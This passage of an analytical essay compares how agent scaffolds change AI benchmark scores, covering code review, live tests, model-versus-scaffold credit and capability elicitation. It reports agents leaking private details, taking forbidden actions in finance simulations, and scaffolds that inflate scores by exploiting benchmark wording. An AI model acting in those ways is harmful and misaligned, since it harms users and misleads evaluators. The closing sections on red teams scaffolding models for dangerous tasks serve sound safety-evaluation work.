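| Average of 18 models | 44.7% | 43.0% | 43.0% | 42.4% | 42.2% |

Claude Code's average is the least useful guide to how a particular model will perform. Of the 19 models, seven scored highest in Claude Code and seven, including all five from OpenAI, scored lowest in it. Chance can't explain the larger gaps, since each score is based on 900 attempts and typically varied by only about 2 points between repeats.

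Matching the scaffold to the model raises the average score only slightly, from 44.7% with pi for all 18 models to 47.0% with each model's best scaffold, and picking the highest of five noisy scores inflates the second figure a little. Using each model's worst scaffold gives 38.2%, so avoiding a bad pairing matters more than finding the best one. This fits the modest benefit that Yao and colleagues found on Harness-Bench. Runta's *Introducing FrontierHarness Eval v1.1*, from a company that sells infrastructure for running agents, also found a different best-value scaffold for each of five models, but only one of the five winners was clear.

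Some pairings seem to score badly because of faults that a team could fix. With Muse Wonder Full in Claude Code, 18.9% of attempts failed every criterion, which suggests that the agent delivered nothing. Excluding those attempts would raise the pass rate to 47.0% and close about half of the 17.9-point gap to pi. The same adjustment reduces Gemini's spread from 9.6 points to about 4.5. Koc and colleagues can't tell whether the model, the scaffold or the infrastructure caused these failures.

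The median spread in scores was 47.9 points across models in the same scaffold and 8.3 points across scaffolds with the same model. Among the five best models, the spread was 7.9 points across models and 9.6 across scaffolds. Koc and colleagues point out that choosing models for their high scores guarantees that those scores are close. But for a team that has already narrowed its choice to the top few models, the scaffold deserves as much attention as the model. Price also matters. GPT-6 Astra cost an estimated $0.60 per attempt in pi and $1.94 in OpenClaw, and passed slightly more often in pi.

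A gain on ShellBench could itself come from fitting the scaffold to the test. In the restaurant task, 828 of 846 attempts chose the right venue but only 220 passed, and 518 failed solely because they didn't name the required source files. A scaffold that always lists its sources could have raised the pass rate on this task from 26% to as much as 87%. Similar criteria appear in 77 of the 100 tasks. The criterion is fair because the user in these tasks asks for sources, but users who don't ask for them would not get most of that gain.

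Switching scaffolds made little difference to safety on average. With each scaffold, between 16.1% and 18.1% of attempts failed a safety criterion, for example by revealing private details or recommending a duplicate payment. An AI judge grades 90 of the tasks, and it agreed with human graders on 89.9% of the individual criteria they checked. Koc works for the foundation behind OpenClaw, which came third among the scaffolds tested.

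### Large gains in simulated offices

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *StarHarness*, aim at company work. They are researchers at ServiceNow, which sells software for managing IT and other business processes. Their method evolves a scaffold for one environment at a time, starting from an open-source scaffold called Stirrup. It uses tasks hidden from the proposer to decide which edits to keep, then tests the result on held-out tasks. With GPT-5.4, between 4 and 12 accepted edits per benchmark produced these results:

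| Benchmark | Base scaffold | Evolved scaffold | Gain on evolution tasks (points) | Gain on held-out tasks (points) | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITBench (finding the cause of a system failure) | 40.0% | 75.0% | 45.0 | 31.7 | 0.70 |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym (IT service requests) | 23.3% | 43.7% | 22.0 | 15.1 | 0.69 |
| AutomationBench (finance workflows) | 57.1% | 83.2% | 23.0 | 29.3 | 1.27 |

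The frozen scaffolds also raised the scores of three other models on each benchmark by 10.7 to 46.3 points. This is one of the better results in the field for transfer to unseen tasks and other models.

The base scaffold, Stirrup, was weak, however. On EnterpriseOps-Gym, unmodified Codex, which anyone could install, scored 41.7%, only two tasks out of 103 behind the evolved scaffold. Much of Stirrup's shortfall came from requests with empty fields, which the server rejects. Codex tidies the tool definitions in a way that prevents many such requests. Stirrup did not, so evolution had to find a similar fix. On the other two benchmarks, the evolved scaffold beat Stirrup by 35.0 and 26.1 points, and beat pi with an automatically optimised prompt by a smaller but still substantial 13.8 and 17.6 points.

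The tests also differ from production. In ITBench, the agent reads a saved snapshot of an incident in a demonstration app, so nothing changes while it investigates and a wrong diagnosis harms nobody. The IT requests run against a test copy of a ServiceNow system, and the finance workflows use simulated apps. One edit ties phrases such as "last week" to the simulation's clock, which a live system wouldn't need. Other edits should still apply in production, such as the rule that a ticket's priority must change together with its impact and urgency.

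A finance department may care most that the number of AutomationBench tasks in which the agent took a forbidden action fell from 20 to 4 out of 100. Esakkiraja and colleagues don't report results from any customer's system, so we don't yet know whether the gains would appear there.

### Whether maintainers would accept the work

The best evidence on the gap between passing a test and being useful comes from code review. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) written by AI agents and 47 human-written ones that the projects had merged. They didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each one. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68 to adjust for strict or inconsistent reviewing.

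After that adjustment, acceptance rates averaged 24.2 points below the SWE-bench scores, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some rejections concerned style or project standards. In others, the change broke something else or didn't fix the reported problem.

METR used one scaffold throughout, so its study can't show how much of a scaffold's gain survives review. But it does suggest what to measure. Let S be the share of tasks on which the agent passes the tests, and m the share of those passing changes that reviewers accept. Then:

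gain in accepted work = S₁m₁ − S₀m₀

If reviewers accept half of the passing changes from each scaffold, a benchmark gain of 8 points becomes a gain of 4. If the new scaffold leads the agent to write longer or messier code, m₁ falls and the gain can disappear. A benchmark can also understate the gain. A scaffold that makes the agent read a project's style guide might add nothing on SWE-bench but get many more changes accepted.

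The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may write cleaner code. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas human developers normally revise a change after feedback. METR expects better prompting to fix many of the problems.

Acceptance rates from ordinary projects are harder to interpret. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, analysed 40,214 pull requests and found that the submitter's characteristics mattered most in whether a project merged the change. An agent popular with experienced contributors would therefore have a higher acceptance rate even if its code were no better.

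Reviewers' habits are changing too. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports a survey in which reviewers were less willing to accept AI-written changes without an explanation, even when the changes passed all automatic checks. The drop was largest for refactoring, where 146 respondents rated the AI version lower and 21 rated it higher. Yet *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that by June 2026 reviewers were leaving only 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as in early 2024. A scaffold introduced during that period could seem to produce more acceptable code because people were reading it less closely.

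### Live comparisons by the makers of coding agents

Companies with many users can run a fairer test by randomly assigning users or requests to different versions of the scaffold and comparing the outcomes. The results below come only from companies that sell the agents and choose which results to publish.

Cursor measures the share of an agent's code that is still in the user's project after a fixed time. It also has a language model read the user's next message. A pasted error trace suggests that the agent failed, and a request for the next feature suggests that it succeeded. Heule and Katz report that using a more expensive model to summarise long histories seemed promising, but Cursor dropped the idea after a live test showed a negligible difference in quality.

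Cursor's semantic search, which finds code by meaning instead of exact text, has both offline and live results. In November 2025, Cursor announced that the feature had made its agent 12.5% more accurate on a set of questions about codebases. ZenML's *Enhancing AI Coding Agent Performance with Custom Semantic Search* (2025) reports that, in live use, users kept 0.3% more of the agent's code, or 2.6% more in projects with at least 1,000 files. Without the feature, requests that showed dissatisfaction rose by 2.2%.

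The two kinds of result measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show what fraction of a benchmark gain reaches users. But Cursor explains the smaller live effect by noting that many requests don't need a search, so the feature can't help with them, and the same reasoning applies to any scaffold. If a change adds 10 points on the tasks it affects, and those tasks are 5% of real requests, users gain half a point overall. A benchmark made up mostly of affected tasks would show nearly the full 10.

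Other live results concern speed or token use. GitHub cut the default tools in its Copilot agent from 40 to 13 and reports benchmark gains of 2 to 5 points with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In live use, it reports that responses finished 400 milliseconds sooner, which does not show whether users got more working code. Cursor's *Dynamic context discovery* reports that loading tool descriptions only when needed cut token use by 46.9% in runs that called an external tool.

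Kiro's *The hidden inefficiencies in AI coding (and how we find them)* describes a problem that Kiro's developers found in their coding agent during live use. The agent used a faulty pattern in 26.1% of its text searches. These searches silently failed, and the agent took about five extra turns to recover from each one. Adding one line to the search tool's description cut the share of faulty patterns to 0.3%. This is a before-and-after comparison, but such a large drop right after a targeted fix is hard to attribute to anything else. The fix made the agent more efficient, though the result doesn't show how many more tasks it completed.

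### A decision with 200 past tasks

A team can get better evidence for its own purposes than any of these sources provide. For example, a team that uses scaffold A and is considering scaffold B could test both on 200 finished tasks from its own codebase. For each task, it would restore the code to its state before the work began, give the agent the original request unedited, and run the same model in both scaffolds without access to the later fix. Hidden tests would check the results. Engineers would then review all the changes without knowing which scaffold produced them. Different engineers would review the two versions of each task, because someone who has read one version will read the other faster.

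All numbers in this example are invented. An hour of an engineer's time costs $90.

| Invented numbers | Scaffold A | Scaffold B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that pass the hidden tests | 120 (60%) | 138 (69%) |
| Model cost for 200 tasks | $160 | $400 |
| Model cost per passing task | $1.33 | $2.90 |
| Review time per change | 12 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Review cost for 200 changes | $3,600 | $6,000 |
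| Changes that reviewers accept | 96 | 99 |
| Total cost per accepted change | $39 | $65 |

B scores 9 points higher than A, so it would rank above A on a leaderboard, and the gain is probably real. If 26 tasks pass only with B and 8 pass only with A, the 95% interval for the gain runs from about 3 to 15 points.

For this team it is the worse choice. B's changes are longer, so they take more time to review, and reviewers reject 39 of those that pass the tests, compared with 24 of A's. The review cost covers all 200 changes because in real use there are no hidden tests to filter out the failures first. B produces three more accepted changes for an extra $2,640, or $880 each. Switching pays only if:

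extra accepted changes × value of each > extra cost

An accepted change would have to save nearly ten hours of an engineer's time to be worth $880. Model cost makes up only $240 of the difference.

The difference of three accepted changes is uncertain. If reviewers accepted only B's change on 19 tasks and only A's on 16, the confidence interval would run from about 9 fewer accepted changes with B to 15 more. At 15 more, each additional accepted change would cost $176, or about two hours of an engineer's time. A team whose typical task takes an engineer half a day should therefore collect more data before rejecting B, while a team whose typical task takes an hour can stay with A.

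Averages over 200 tasks can also hide a small group on which B is much better, and the team could use B for those alone. It could also try to make B less expensive. If an instruction to keep changes short cut B's review time to 12 minutes and affected nothing else, the extra accepted changes would cost $80 each. But new rules can have side effects. *Training Agents to Evolve with Their Harness* (2026) describes a scaffold for a digital avatar on a livestream shopping service. Its first revision raised accuracy from 82.4 to 92.1 but lowered effectiveness, and its second brought both above 92. Adding more rules for rare cases then made one or both worse. The team would therefore have to rerun the comparison with the new instruction, preferably on tasks it hadn't used when writing that instruction.

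## Deciding whether the ability came from the model or from the scaffold

When a new scaffold raises a score and the weights stay fixed, the added ability may have come from the scaffold rather than the model. The evolved ALFWorld scaffolds, for example, won games without calling their model. They show that a higher score doesn't in general mean the model had the ability all along, an inference the unhobbling argument depends on. An evaluator has to find out what the scaffold added before crediting the model.

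### Obstacles, knowledge and computation

The model may already have been able to do the task, and the scaffold just removed an incidental obstacle, such as a bug that cut off the instructions. In its guidelines on elicitation (getting a model to perform as well as it can), METR (2024) calls these failures "spurious". A fix for a spurious failure works on nearly every kind of task.

The scaffold may instead have supplied knowledge or strategy. In that case, someone who understood the task wrote down facts, rules or a procedure, which the model follows or the scaffold's code carries out. This can be hard to tell apart from removing an obstacle, since a model may also need to be told today's date or how its tools work. METR counts a gap as an obstacle if one piece of text would help on all tasks, and as a real limitation of the model if each task needs its own hint. METR describes these categories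 as informed guesses that it hasn't tested.

The scaffold may also have used more computation, through extra attempts, longer runs or a search. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *More compute, more capability* that raising the limit on an agent's computation changes how difficult a task it can solve and how fast the best models seem to be improving.

The explanations make different predictions:

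| The scaffold... | Gain on other tasks | Gain with another model | Most useful test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed an obstacle | Wherever the obstacle occurs | Only if that model meets the same obstacle | Does a short, general fix give the same gain? |
| Supplied knowledge or strategy | Only where the knowledge applies | For any model that lacks the knowledge and can use it | Does a much weaker model score nearly as well in the scaffold? |
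| Spent more computation | Where the agent can check or compare attempts | For most models | Does the base scaffold do as well on the same budget? |

All three explanations predict that a stronger model will usually gain less, because it meets fewer obstacles, knows more and needs fewer attempts. All three also allow broad transfer, even the one based on knowledge, since a rule such as "rebuild the program before testing it again" helps on many benchmarks. Because the predictions overlap so much, a transfer ratio can count against an explanation but can seldom establish one.

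### Computation beyond the model's own reach

Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) prove in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* that extra computation can do more than bring out what a model can already do, even though the model performs every step. Their example task is to decide whether any route leads from point s to point t in a network of N points joined by one-way arrows.

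In the example, the model only has to look up the answers to questions such as "is there an arrow from u to v?" The scaffold keeps a list of the points reached so far, queries the model about arrows leading out of them, and adds each new point to the list. After at most N² queries, the list shows whether t can be reached.

Without the scaffold, the model has to solve the whole problem in one pass, perhaps after a short chain of thought. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can perform only a fixed number of parallel steps, however large the network is. A short chain of thought doesn't change this. If the model can choose among k tokens and writes c × log₂ n of them for an input of length n, the number of possible chains is:

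k^(c log₂ n) = n^(c log₂ k)

This number grows slowly enough for a circuit of fixed depth to check every possible chain at once. If NL ⊄ TC⁰, as is widely believed in complexity theory, no such circuit can solve every route-finding problem. The model and the scaffold together can then do something the model alone cannot, even though the scaffold contains no information about the particular network.

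Gai and colleagues found a similar gap in practice. They put Qwen3-1.7B in a scaffold that collects many attempts at a competition problem and has the model merge them in stages. With 85 calls per problem, it scored 43.6%, compared with about 31% for the model alone. They then trained the same model on records of the scaffold's successful runs, and its score levelled off near 36%. A 4-billion-parameter model trained in the same way scored higher than the scaffolded 1.7B model.

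The proof covers only short chains of thought. In an experiment on modular arithmetic, a model trained to write a long enough chain matched the scaffold's results without using it. Current reasoning models may write many thousands of tokens before they answer, so the theorem doesn't establish that they need a search scaffold. But it shows that "the model's own ability" is undefined unless we specify how long the model may think.

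### Strong models building scaffolds for a weak one

*AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is a good test of the knowledge explanation. It used four benchmarks of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know, believe or want. An example is inferring that a character who left the room before someone moved an object will still expect to find it in the old place.

A builder model received 195 questions with answers and wrote a scaffold to help a target model on the full set of 3,900. Eight models served as builders, and the main target was GPT-5.4-mini. All 57 scaffolds built for it beat its unaided score:

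| Benchmark | GPT-5.4-mini unaided | Average of 57 scaffolds | Scaffolds it built itself | Scaffolds built by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigToM | 50.3% | 93.9% | 98.1% | 100% |
| Hi-ToM | 56.9% | 70.8% | 64.9% | 80.3% |
| MMToM-QA | 41.2% | 70.1% | 61.9% | 84.2% |
| MuMA-ToM | 46.9% | 70.7% | 47.4% | 85.7% |
| Average | 48.8% | 76.3% | 68.1% | 87.5% |

The average gain was 27.5 points. GPT-5.4, the larger model, averaged 61.9% without a scaffold, so the typical scaffold raised scores more than upgrading to that model would have. The best scaffold scored 91.2% and beat GPT-5.4 on all four benchmarks.

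Qian, Zhao and colleagues write that scaffolding recovers "latent competence" in the target, but they also call the builder a "compiler of task competence", which would make the builder the source of the gains. The records of individual answers favour the second interpretation. In the 18 runs that have such records, code answered about 60% of the questions on average without calling GPT-5.4-mini, and accuracy rose with that share (r = 0.72). One scaffold, built by Claude Opus 4.7, answered every question with code, without calling GPT-5.4-mini, and scored 87.9%, a gain of 39.1 points.

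The paper cites larger gains where the target model had more room to improve (r = 0.75) as evidence of latent competence, but this pattern would appear even if the target had no hidden ability. A program that scores 87.9% regardless of the model adds 39.1 points for GPT-5.4-mini, which scored 48.8% unaided, and 11.8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which scored 76.1%. Five builders made scaffolds for both models, with average gains of 26.2 points for GPT-5.4-mini and 11.0 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

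### How much depended on the builder

GPT-5.4-mini gained 38.7 points with scaffolds built by GPT-5.5 and half as much, 19.3 points, with scaffolds it built itself. Most of the self-built gain came from BigToM. On the other three benchmarks, GPT-5.4-mini's own scaffolds added 9.7 points on average and GPT-5.5's added 35.1, so almost three-quarters of the gain on those benchmarks depended on having a better builder. GPT-5.5 may have been the better builder because it understood the tasks better or because it was a better programmer.

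Even the self-built gain only partly reflects an ability to answer the questions. GPT-5.4-mini could use the 195 labelled examples to check which rules worked, and in the five self-built runs with records, code answered between 31% and 75% of the questions. Writing a program that solves a class of puzzles is a real ability of the model, but it differs from solving a puzzle on first reading.

A further experiment could separate these possibilities. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 would each build scaffolds under two rules, one allowing code to answer questions and one requiring every answer to come from GPT-5.4-mini. The researchers would then freeze the scaffolds and test them on new stories by human writers, since code can exploit the repetitive wording of generated ones. If GPT-5.4-mini's own scaffolds did about as well as GPT-5.5's when code couldn't answer questions, GPT-5.4-mini probably had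 the ability and needed only some organisation. If GPT-5.5's scaffolds still did better, GPT-5.5 was adding something as the builder. If only the scaffolds with answering code failed on the new stories, that code had relied on the benchmarks' wording.

Running the 57 existing scaffolds with a far weaker model in place of GPT-5.4-mini would also be informative, and much cheaper. Qian, Zhao and colleagues instead built separate scaffolds for Gemini, so their results don't measure transfer between models.

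### Practical signs

**How task-specific the scaffold is.** One test is to remove the parts that would be useless on a different kind of task and run the scaffold again. Length is a poor guide, because a thousand lines may only manage files, while the LiveMath shortcut fits in one sentence. All 57 scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini enforced an answer format, which is a general technique. Forty-five also had rules more specific to these benchmarks, for handling negated questions or for telling "most likely" from "least likely". Those 45 averaged 9 points more than the other 12, though the two groups also differed in other ways.

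**Whether a weak model does nearly as well.** Qian, Liu and Ji (2026), in *UserHarness*, designed a theory-of-mind scaffold by hand. It turns each story into a record of who saw what, works out what each character believes, and checks every answer option against the record. With a direct prompt, GPT-5.4 led the much smaller Qwen3-14B by 26.8 points over five benchmarks. Inside UserHarness it led by 0.6. A score that hardly depends on the model is weak evidence about the model. (Both models scored about 95% in the scaffold, so part of the convergence is a ceiling effect. A harder test would show how much.)

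One check is whether a short, general instruction gives the same gain as the scaffold. Qian, Liu and Ji also tried telling the models to organise their reasoning around what each character observes, believes and wants. This raised GPT-5.4-mini's score on BigToM from 76.4% to 96.7%, but changed its scores on Hi-ToM, MMToM-QA and MuMA-ToM by only −1.0 to +3.1 points. So the model could already do BigToM once it had a hint about method. This hint wasn't enough for the other three benchmarks, though a different one might have been.

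The BigToM result also casts doubt on the baseline in *AI4AI at Test-Time*. On BigToM's two-choice questions, GPT-5.4-mini scored 50.3% and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 49%, about what guessing would give. GPT-5.4-mini reached 76.4% with another plain prompt, so the original prompt or the way the software read the answers probably lowered both models' scores. With 76.4% as the BigToM baseline, the average gain over the four benchmarks falls from 27.5 to about 21 points.

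BigToM also shows that a model may be able to do the work itself even when a scaffold's code produced the score. In the scaffolds with records, code answered about 94% of the benchmark's questions, but the model could have answered nearly all of them without it.

### Treating the model and scaffold as one system

Zhang and colleagues would object to dividing the credit, because they think an agent's benchmark score is well defined only for the model and scaffold together. The scaffold supplies the model's input at each step, and information from earlier steps reaches the model only if the scaffold includes it. People who use the agent also use the two together.

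The UserHarness scores show why a division can be arbitrary. Moving from Qwen3-14B with a direct prompt to GPT-5.4 in UserHarness raises the score from 45.9% to 95.6%:

| Order of changes | Credit to the model (points) | Credit to the scaffold (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Change the model first | 26.8 | 23.0 |
| Change the scaffold first | 0.6 | 49.1 |

Both rows are correct. The model's share depends on the order because the better model and the scaffold fix many of the same failures.

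Yet people often have to change the model or the scaffold while keeping the other, so they need to know what each contributes. Zhang and colleagues accept this and recommend either using one disclosed scaffold for all models or varying both model and scaffold in a grid. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) takes the second approach with agents for scientific work, and notes that studies rarely measure the two contributions separately.

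### Scoring a model without special preparation

Others want every model tested with the same plain scaffold, which keeps developers' engineering out of the comparison. This was ARC Prize's original policy for ARC-AGI-3, and Epoch AI recommends mini-SWE-agent for comparing models on coding tasks.

But, as OpenAI argued about ARC-AGI-3, no plain scaffold is neutral. Zhang and colleagues cite SWE-bench Pro results in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. The lower figure would mislead a buyer who plans to use Claude Code.

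*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to choose prompts and settings according to the purpose of the test, but always to grade outputs in the same way. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. If the aim is to test a particular prompt, the prompt and settings should stay constant across models. If the aim is to learn what a model can do, each model may need different ones, because a model's results with a bad prompt show little about what it could do with a good one. Agent evaluations are formally outside the guidance's scope, but it says that many of its practices apply to them.

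### Tuning scaffolds to estimate what a model could do

Safety evaluators tune scaffolds because a low score can be falsely reassuring. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from July 2025, says that without elicitation an evaluator may greatly underestimate what a skilled or malicious user could achieve. It also says that current methods are often "poorly transferable across models and tasks", so an evaluator can't tune one scaffold and rely on it for every later model.

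The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests guarding against overfitting by trying ideas by hand on two to five items, tuning on 70–80% of the rest and keeping the other 20–30% for the final score. Its guidance describes tuning on the tasks used for the reported score as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

METR follows a similar procedure when it measures time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human expert time, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures on a small development set. They then run the agent six times on each task in a larger test set.

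METR's usual scaffolds are simpler than commercial products. ReAct is a plain loop of actions and results. Triframe calls the model once for strategic advice, several times to propose actions, and several more times to rate the proposals, then carries out the best one. Sceptics expected Claude Code and Codex, which have had far more engineering, to produce much longer time horizons.

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no statistically significant difference between Claude Code and ReAct with Claude Opus 4.5, or between Codex and Triframe with GPT-5. METR resampled its results many times to see how often each scaffold came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, while Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

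METR suggests that the products' strengths may not suit its tasks. People mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively and check in on the work, whereas METR's agents work alone. In Codex, GPT-5 often finished by offering to do more, although no user was there to reply. METR also notes that its adaptations of both products were somewhat rough, and that GPT-5-Codex might have done better in Codex than GPT-5 did. The comparison makes it less likely that METR's choice of scaffold led it to greatly underestimate these two models, but an untried scaffold might still do much better.

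### When a scaffold that doesn't transfer still matters

Suppose a model completes 10% of one kind of dangerous task in a general scaffold. After weeks of tuning the scaffold, an evaluator gets the model to 45% on new tasks of that kind, but the tuned scaffold gives no gain on other work or with other models. The transfer ratio is zero for both, and the result is poor evidence about the model's general ability. For a risk assessment, 45% is still the more relevant figure, because a malicious user needs only one model and one kind of task. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* describes red teams that stand in for a user trying to scaffold a model for a dangerous task.

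METR's guidelines call a failure a "tradeoff" if an easy fix for it on one kind of task may hurt performance on another. For example, a browsing tool may need special code to read certain websites. METR lets evaluators either repair these failures when they appear in the test or fix the main ones during development and count the rest as real failures. Repairing them during the test makes sense if the user of concern would also write the special code.

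The gain still has to hold on new tasks of the same dangerous kind, since a high score from a scaffold that contains the test answers is no evidence of risk. It also matters who could build the scaffold. AISI considers how malicious actors differ in technical skill, subject expertise and computing resources. If a specialist wrote the decisive steps into the scaffold, its score overstates what a novice could do alone with the model. But a novice could use a specialist's scaffold if it were published, just as GPT-5.5's theory-of-mind scaffolds run on GPT-5.4-mini without further help from GPT-5.5.

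A failed attempt at elicitation is weaker evidence than a successful one, because someone may find a better scaffold later. In 2024, AISI listed the release of new agent frameworks among the reasons to test a model again. METR asks evaluators to declare that they don't know of an easy way to improve the score dramatically, and recommends having another team try to do so.
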